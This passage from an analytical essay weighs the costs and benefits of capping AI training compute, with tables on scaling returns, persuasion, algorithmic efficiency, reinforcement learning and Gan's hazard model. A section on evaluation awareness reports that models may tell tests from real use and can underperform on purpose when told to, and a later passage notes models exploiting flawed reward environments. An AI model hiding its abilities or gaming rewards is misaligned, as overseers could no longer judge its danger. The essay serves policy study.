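| Models compared | Persuasion gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical later training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own later training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Scale still makes models more persuasive in conversation, but not by much. Leading models moved opinion by about 10.6 points, and at 1.59 points per tenfold increase in scale, doubling that would take between six and seven tenfold increases. Later training can matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points when compared directly. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger.

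A cap on large runs would miss one case in the study's 2025 preprint. A model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by about 6 points. When the researchers had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, matching or beating the older GPT-4o's effect.

For persuasion, g_danger is positive but small, and it doesn't seem to have fallen. The harm could still be large, since a one-point shift can decide a close election.

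Some other harms may no longer depend on the largest models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten chips of an old type, which anyone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, provided enough computing power for any of these campaigns. Ordinary commercial and scientific uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, needed more.

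Puri measured the compute needed to run the models, not to train them, and admits that models of this size may not yet be good enough to make every campaign succeed. But if they are good enough, a larger training run adds little to these dangers, while it may still add much useful ability. The cap would then be in the bottom row of the first table, preventing 15 cents of harm for each dollar.

### Do larger models recognise tests?

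All these measurements assume that a model does its best when tested. A model that recognised a test could hide what it can do. If larger models were better at this, measured danger would level off while real danger kept growing, and a government would wrongly conclude that g_danger was low.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs that models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They studied 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, and recorded each model's average internal activity on prompts that resembled tests and on prompts that resembled ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activity that should separate the two kinds of prompt. They used this direction as a probe and scored it on 400 new prompts, where 0.5 is chance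 and 1 is perfect separation. The separation grew with model size, roughly as a power law.

They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern, because they suspected that the test material was in Qwen's training data. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family.

| Family | Probe score, from the smallest model to the largest |
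|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

Neither family follows a power law, and in Gemma 2 the larger models were worse. When Manek asked the models whether a prompt was a test, the smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, about the same as guessing. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the material.

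The ability seems common. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe scored above 0.7 on all six open-weight models tested. It remains doubtful that the ability grows with model size. These studies vary the number of parameters and don't measure compute directly, and a probe can detect that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model acts on it.

AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, but had no evidence of models doing so on their own. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected, because it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Anyone who finds that the growth of dangerous abilities has flattened faster than that of useful ones should rule out the possibility that tests missed dangerous abilities before relying on that finding.

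### Do larger models make more dangerous mistakes?

A model can also do harm without anybody intending it, either because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats the task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0.

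The researchers gave the same questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, usually at least 30 times each. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Errors by leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini also became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

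Total error shrank with scale even where incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.10 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 50%, yet the large model has less bias and less variance. Hägele and colleagues found that performance improved with size at every level of difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions. For accidents on a fixed set of tasks, g_danger is therefore negative, and a cap would make things worse.

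But people give AI different tasks as it improves. If a better model makes half as many mistakes, but its owner trusts it with work where each mistake does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by half. Tests of a fixed task won't detect that increase, because it comes from how people use the model.

The results are mildly reassuring about one of the worst possibilities, a very capable system that steadily pursues a goal nobody wanted. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the goal in that experiment was clear and correct. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias will remain as the model becomes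 more capable.

### Which dangers matter most?

Because different dangers grow at different rates, g_danger has to be an average of those rates, weighted by how much expected harm each danger contributes. Suppose hacking and biological weapons keep pace with usefulness, as the evidence roughly suggests, while persuasion and fraud grow a tenth as fast, which is a guess. Suppose also that R' is still one and a half times V'. If hacking and biological weapons make up 90% of R', danger as a whole grows 91% as fast as usefulness, and the cap prevents about $1.37 of harm for each dollar it costs. If they make up only half, it prevents about 83 cents. The cap breaks even when they make up about 63%.

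Someone who worries mainly about mass-casualty attacks can therefore keep treating dangerous and useful abilities as growing at the same rate. If the main worry is propaganda and scams, they should expect a cap to provide even less safety than the symmetry objection implies.

The evidence that dangerous and useful abilities grow at different rates is weak, and most of it suggests that dangerous abilities grow more slowly, which counts against the cheap-pause argument. It doesn't refute the argument, because useful abilities were still improving in all the periods these studies cover, so nobody has yet observed what happens to dangerous abilities after useful ones stall. Hacking, for instance, could keep improving if developers kept finding good training data for it after they had run out for other work.

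But the less a dangerous ability overlaps with useful ones, the easier it should be to deal with directly. AISI suggests that companies can more easily block a kind of misuse when few harmless requests resemble it, because they lose less by refusing. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. They still succeeded both times, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections cheaply. So a cap helps most against dangerous abilities that overlap little with useful ones, in models whose developers can't control how people use them.

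## If training is capped, can capability and danger grow by other routes?

Models can keep improving quickly even if the scaling return, g, is close to zero. Developers also improve them by finding better methods and data, training them further after pretraining, and letting them reason for longer.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with about 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Suppose progress continues at 14 points a year and the largest runs grow about fivefold a year (0.7 of a tenfold step), as in earlier examples. Larger runs then contribute 0.7 × g points a year, and other routes contribute the rest. The table shows what happens if a government caps runs at today's size and the other routes continue at the same pace.

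| g | Points a year from larger runs | Points a year from other routes | Time to gain 42 points under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6 years |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 3 years 2 months |
| 0 | 0 | 14.0 | 3 years |

Without a cap, those 42 points take three years. If g is 1, the cap delays them by about two months. People who fear the resulting model gain the same time that people who want it lose, so the existence of other routes doesn't by itself undermine the symmetry objection.

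But developers will probably respond to the cap. A company that may not carry out a larger run has chips, money and researchers to spare, and it will put some of them into the other routes. Let s be the share of the forgone capability that this extra effort recovers, and let R₂ be the expected harm from each point recovered. If a point is worth V' however developers gain it, then

cost = g·D·V'·(1 − s)

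benefit = g·D·(R' − s·R₂)

The next table is for a cap that would prevent a gain of 10 points if nobody responded to it, with V' still at $100 million and R' still at $150 million.

| Share recovered, s | Harm per recovered point, R₂ | Value forgone ($ million) | Harm prevented ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
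| 1.2 | 150 | −200 | −300 |

If recovered points are as dangerous as the lost ones, the ratio of benefit to cost stays at 1.5 and the cap has less effect. If they are less dangerous, the cap improves safety at little cost. If they are more dangerous, the cap can increase expected harm, and at R₂ = 200 it does so once developers recover more than three quarters of what they lost. In the last row the cap backfires completely, because the redirected effort produces more capability than the forbidden runs would have. Since g multiplies both the cost and the benefit, flat returns alone don't determine which row applies.

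### What GPT-4o and o3 have in common

OpenAI's models show how much capability can come from outside pretraining. Kaplan compared the models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
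| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points more, while o3 had almost the same loss and scored 22 points more. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. A cap on pretraining compute could easily have had the same effect, because GPT-4.5 was a much larger model.

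Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all 22 points. o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 don't, so the comparison combines the effects of later training and more inference compute. OpenAI may also have improved other parts of the training between releases.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's progress came mostly from outside pretraining, which makes the period close to an accidental trial of a pretraining cap. Capping pretraining at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have failed by a wide margin to hold AI at that level. But reinforcement learning and long reasoning were new then and took little compute to expand, and a cap that starts today would take effect when both are further developed.

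### How far can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning go?

Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training with reinforcement learning than with pretraining.

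Ord also worked out the returns from OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Results for o3 fit the pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

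Ord compared these routes with pretraining by using earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a thousandfold increase in inference compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute is about the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Ord calls the result an educated guess. The last column converts it into points, assuming g is 8 for pretraining.

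| Type of compute | Increase worth one GPT-sized step | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold | 8.0 |
| Inference | 1,000-fold | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000-fold | 2.7 |

Reinforcement learning has the poorest return of the three, but it still brought rapid progress because developers started by using very little compute for it. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from the company xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had expanded reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Another million-fold increase would need a million times the total compute,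 so Ord concluded that this route was nearly exhausted and that more progress would have to come from inference.

Progress didn't slow in the months that followed. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Ord's slopes may still be right, since pretraining had begun to improve again and developers can get more out of reinforcement learning by designing better tasks. But the slopes were a poor guide to the overall pace of AI progress, for the same reason that a low g is.

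Flat returns to pretraining also mean that a developer loses less by shifting a capped budget toward reinforcement learning. Suppose a cap covers the whole training run, and a developer raises reinforcement learning's share of compute from 1% to 90%. Pretraining compute falls about tenfold, while reinforcement learning compute rises 90-fold, which is worth about 5 points at Ord's rate. If g for pretraining is 8, the developer loses 8 points to gain 5, so the shift isn't worth making. If g is 1, it gains the same 5 points and loses only 1, without using more compute.

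A training cap does not limit longer reasoning. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that the laws then being prepared in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the way to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. Caputo's evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits looks weaker after the falling losses of 2026, but a law based on pretraining compute still does not cover capability gained through longer reasoning.

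Cost limits how far inference can grow, because someone pays for it every time the model answers. If a reply costs one cent, reasoning a thousand times as long raises the price to $10. A company that answers a million customers a day would then pay $10 million a day instead of $10,000, and would probably decline. A criminal with one valuable target might pay, and so might a laboratory looking for one good drug. So the points a capped developer recovers through longer reasoning are probably worth less to ordinary users than the points lost to the cap, while some of the danger remains in full. The cost limit also weakens over time, because developers can save the best long answers and train the next model to reach them more quickly.

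### Would a limit on pretraining push developers towards something worse?

Kaplan supports the idea of shared limits but objects to basing them on loss alone. A compute cap avoids one of the problems with loss-based limits, which is that developers could get round them by deliberately worsening a model's loss.

Kaplan's worry that labs would turn to reinforcement learning also applies to a cap on pretraining compute. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan considers this route riskier because it may be more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Developers build environments for this training, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

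In the terms used above, Kaplan argues that R₂ is larger than R'. The incidents are some evidence that reinforcement learning can make models dangerous. They don't show that a point of capability gained this way is more dangerous than one gained by pretraining. People let a model act on their behalf only after it has had some later training, so nobody observes the harms of pretraining alone. Developers also have strong reasons to expand reinforcement learning even without a cap, so a cap is responsible only for the extra reinforcement learning it causes.

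The possible size of that extra amount depends on whether the two stages can replace each other. Pachocki describes the later methods as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning on a fixed base should eventually run out of intelligence to harness, s would fall the longer the cap lasted, and a limit on pretraining would slow all progress after a delay.

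Larsen and colleagues are less confident about this. They think it plausible that further training of existing pretrained models, without more pretraining, could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems within the same limit. They still favour the limit because they think it can be useful even if it doesn't cover gains outside pretraining, unless it displaces a better measure. They expect a first standard to make it easier to add others.

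That reply is right when s is below 1 and the other routes are no more dangerous than pretraining. But it doesn't answer Kaplan's worry, because the limit in the fourth row of the table is also incomplete and still does harm.

### How quickly do better methods erode a fixed cap?

A cap stated in FLOP permits more capability every year, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after t years a developer under a cap of 10^26 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 × 3^t FLOP when the cap was set.

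| Years after the cap begins | What 10^26 FLOP is worth in starting-year terms | Cap that would hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

After two years, the cap permits almost ten times as much effective compute as its drafters intended. To hold capability constant, a government would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and after five years the cap would apply to runs that hundreds of organisations could afford.

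Other evidence suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han report a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models over six years. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives about 44-fold in total, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the cap would be equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^26 after two years.

Patel and Han also doubt that compute savings are the right measure of researchers' progress on the model side. Much of that work made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and fitting bigger models into memory. Such improvements would have little use under a cap. Better data would still help, but the supply of internet text is limited and developers can sort through it only so many times. Nobody outside the labs knows how far AI-written text can extend that supply.

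Another reason to expect slower progress under a cap is that some methods pay off only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how this affects measured progress. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, so, like a cap, it raises the question of how much methods help without more compute.

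In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company says its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient. But if it had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. At constant compute, then, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient, and the rest of the gain came from using them in a larger run.

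Under a cap, the lower figure applies. At 2.5-fold a year, 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to 6.25 × 10^26 after two years, compared with 9 × 10^26 at 3-fold a year, a difference of only 0.16 of a tenfold step. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. An estimate that averages over many years of fast-growing compute might need a larger correction.

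All these figures express better methods as extra compute, so the methods add little if returns are flat. Making 10^26 FLOP worth nine times as much adds 7.6 points at g = 8 but less than one point at g = 1. Someone who believes that returns are flat, and that better methods only save compute, should therefore expect the best models to stop improving even without a cap. The savings would still let many more developers match the best existing model, because after two years a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25.

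Puri found something like this among more than 5,000 open models. The size a model needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. That figure probably exaggerates the progress, because size isn't the same as training compute and some developers may have tailored their models to the benchmarks. But a cap on the largest training runs doesn't stop smaller models from matching the abilities of earlier, larger ones.

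If the curve is flat, developers need methods that raise the whole curve or make it slope upwards again for the best models to keep improving. Reasoning did this after GPT-4o. A yearly efficiency rate describes such a change poorly, because at g = 1, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would be equivalent to a 10^22-fold increase in training compute.

### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

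Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. Barnett examined this by listing 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the chips the researchers had.

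Many of the innovations took very little computation by today's standards. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 million times as large. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. One of these is ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model over many chips, although its developers had hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second.

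Barnett then asked how many of the innovations different compute caps would have ruled out. Limiting an organisation to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or eight H100 chips, which cost $240,000 at $30,000 each, would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that neither compute caps nor American controls on chip exports are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own.

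The requirements are growing, though. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used in the experiments rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels, which are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025, might restrict such innovations.

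Barnett acknowledges limits of the method, some of which bias the estimate in opposite directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of checking that an idea still holds in large models, so developing an innovation takes more compute than estimated. But the researchers weren't short of compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test, so they might need less than they used. The list of innovations also leaves out closed companies' secret innovations and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's habit of citing its own work affects which innovations are included.

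A larger problem is that the study counts innovations without measuring how much each one contributed. A tight cap would have slowed progress a great deal if the half of innovations that survived it had produced a tenth of the total efficiency gain, but hardly at all if that half had produced nine tenths. Barnett leaves that measurement to future work. Davidson's point also matters here, because researchers limited to small experiments could discard a method that looks useless at their scale.

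None of this supports a cap of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs, because the median experiment that Barnett projects for 2028 would use only a hundredth of that. Such a cap could even free compute for experiments. A developer that had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP but may use only 10^26 would have 9 × 10^26 FLOP left over, enough for 900 median-sized experiments.

### Can a cap make progress faster?

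In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes argued that pausing large training runs could redirect effort into work that does more harm than the runs would have. He reasoned that scaling and algorithmic research compete for the same people and money, so holding back scaling speeds up algorithmic research. He concluded that a pause is probably good if scaled-up language models are on course to become transformative AI, but probably counterproductive if transformative AI will need a quite different kind of system, because better algorithms are then what is missing.

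Byrnes thinks that, with good enough algorithms, the compute behind GPT-4 would be more than enough for transformative AI, and perhaps much less would be enough. The evidence is the human brain, which Byrnes estimates performs fewer operations per second than one good AI chip. If Byrnes is right, no cap that allows ordinary business could stop people from running such a system once someone had invented it.

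Byrnes's argument and the cheap-pause argument both start from the premise that larger language models lead nowhere. In the cheap-pause argument, this premise means that little is lost by giving up the training runs. Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion because he sees those runs as a distraction that keeps talented people away from more dangerous work.

The first table in this section shows that when larger runs add little, a cap can speed AI up even if the redirected effort only slightly increases progress on other routes. At g = 10, larger runs and other routes each add 7 points a year, so a cap speeds AI up only if the redirected effort doubles progress on the other routes. At g = 1, larger runs add 0.7 points a year and other routes add 13.3, so an increase of just over 5% is enough.

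But flat returns also reduce how much effort a cap can redirect. A developer that knows its larger runs are useless will already have moved its researchers to something better, so the cap changes nothing. Byrnes's mechanism applies only if developers keep scaling even though it doesn't work, either by mistake or because their rivals do. To steer them deliberately towards research that works, a government would have to understand AI research better than the labs do. A cap could have that effect by accident, but we shouldn't treat that as likely.

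The claim that scaling and algorithmic work compete is also only partly true. They compete for money, but Patel and Han describe much of model research as removing obstacles to scaling, and Barnett's figures show researchers using more compute for new ideas each year. OpenAI's record gives some support to both views. While its pretraining stalled, its reasoning models advanced quickly, as Byrnes would expect. Then in 2026 its pretraining sped up, and the other routes didn't visibly slow down. Total resources were growing, so one kind of work could expand without the other shrinking.

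Byrnes proposes slowing algorithmic progress by keeping important ideas out of public papers and code, and by asking managers not to reward researchers for publishing, but doesn't expect this to gain much time. Larsen and colleagues would go further and limit both pretraining runs and progress in pretraining methods, partly because developers would otherwise accumulate methods they aren't allowed to use. Limits on algorithmic progress are much harder to enforce than limits on compute, since a method can consist of a few lines of code.

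### Limits on total compute, on chips and on results

A cap on single training runs slows the growth of danger when larger runs are the main source of new dangerous ability and other routes depend on them. The best case for it is Pachocki's view that everything after pretraining draws on the intelligence of the base model. If returns are flat, however, larger runs add little, so any danger that is still growing must come from somewhere else, and the cap mostly changes what developers do with their chips. Whether that is harmless depends on R₂. Kaplan gives reasons to think R₂ is high for reinforcement learning, and Byrnes does the same for new kinds of system, but neither has measured it.

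A government could instead limit a developer's total compute. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments would then share one budget, so a developer couldn't use the compute from a forbidden training run for 900 experiments. Barnett suggests that regulators could enforce such a budget through counters built into chips or through shared computing centres, and reset it each month.

A limit on total compute also restricts inference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses roughly 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users, so a total budget of 10^26 a year would end nine tenths of a service that people use every day. The government could avoid this loss by exempting inference, but developers could then use the exemption to let models reason for longer and to generate training data. A total limit can therefore prevent much more harm than a cap on single runs, but only because it restricts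 the uses of compute whose returns aren't flat, which is also why its economic cost is no longer small.

Limits on chips have the same problem, but unlike a FLOP budget, they would restrict innovations like ZeRO, which need many fast chips but few operations. To slow the search for methods in 2028, the limit would have to be near 1,000 H100s per organisation, or about $30 million worth at the price above. No company could serve millions of users on that. A government could let large companies keep chips for serving users and forbid experiments on those chips, but its inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, and a simple count of compute was meant to avoid that kind of supervision.

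Kaplan proposes tracking results as well as inputs. Alongside loss, developers would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures count gains from reinforcement learning, better methods and longer reasoning, so a developer gains nothing by switching between them. But the measures depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests, and they can give a final score only after the model is trained.

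## Does a cap buy time for safety research if capability is barely moving?

Many people who want to slow AI down mainly want to gain time. If researchers learn to make a given model less dangerous, expected harm falls even though capability stays the same. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety progress takes time, and that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most of the research. A cap could then be worth having for the extra months alone, even if it reduced capability only a little.

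### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers four ways to slow it within one country. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A government could instead set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, or let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The group's ideal is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

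In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wants companies to slow down without stopping. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

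Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could get longer. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

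These proposals are for a world where AI is improving quickly. Amodei wants to slow down because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, and the AI Futures Project is most confident about pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering. Someone who thinks returns are flat can't use their arguments unchanged.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the argument for buying time precise enough to test. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the rate per month at which it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

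hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·F'(t)]·e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work). F'(t) is how much capability developers add per month.

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of that capability in use. The longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is step hazard, the danger per unit of new capability. It exists because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both.

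If the hazard summed over all the months is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Slowing down can increase risk if safety doesn't improve in the meantime. Suppose a developer takes twice as long to make the same gain in capability and learns nothing about safety. The total step hazard stays the same because the developer still takes every step, but the total state hazard doubles because a model of each level stays in use for twice as long. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and delays the final model by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

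### From 75% to 8%

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, capability goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan looks for policies that keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

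In the policy with the lowest reported risk, the developer spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then carries out the original 18 months of development, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so capability research now needs only an eighth of the developer's compute instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at exactly 69%, and 2% at the central estimate. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. If a government could rule out productivity below the central estimate, it could choose a milder policy, with 7.5 months of learning at the start. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value of their services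 over five years, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8%.

All of this depends on judgments. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure "for the sake of example" and guessed that good regulation could reduce it to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the guess to be right, each month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the real figure. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. The estimate that a year would cut the risk from 75% to 8% therefore assumes that AI is extremely dangerous and that safety research works well.

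### What happens when capability stands still?

Gan doesn't consider flat returns, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from the formula. If capability hardly moves, F'(t) is close to zero, and so is step hazard, with or without a cap. State hazard remains because people keep using existing models. Safety researchers have time even without a cap, since no stronger model is about to arrive.

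If capability doesn't change for a year whether or not there is a cap, F and the number of months are the same in both cases. If developers also give safety research the same share of compute, S is the same too, and the cap makes no difference to the hazard.

Capability may still rise by other routes. The table uses the delays to a 42-point gain from the earlier example, which assumes these routes keep their pace. It shows how each delay changes the hazard of the resulting model if safety knowledge grows at Gan's rate.

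| g | Delay caused by the cap | Hazard of the resulting model, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 months | 5% |
| 5 | 12 months | 36% |
| 1 | 1.9 months | 85% |
| 0 | none | 100% |

At g = 1, the cap gives safety researchers less than two extra months. That delay still has some value on Gan's figures, because cutting all later hazard by 15% would reduce a 75% risk to about 69%. The first months of extra learning also remove the most hazard, so a short delay prevents more harm per month than a long one. To that extent, the symmetry objection underestimates the safety benefit of caps that cost little.

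But a speed-up of just over 5% on the other routes is enough to cancel the two-month delay and the extra learning that comes with it. The delay from the cap shrinks to zero as g approaches zero.

### Moving compute into safety research

A cap can add protection on a plateau if it changes what developers do with their chips. In Gan's calibration, S grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05))

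where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. Half of the usual progress needs no compute of its own, since developers learn some things just by studying models in use. The rest grows with the square root of the compute, so eleven times as much compute makes safety research only about 2.2 times as fast.

Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The table shows how state hazard changes over a year at different safety shares when capability stands still.

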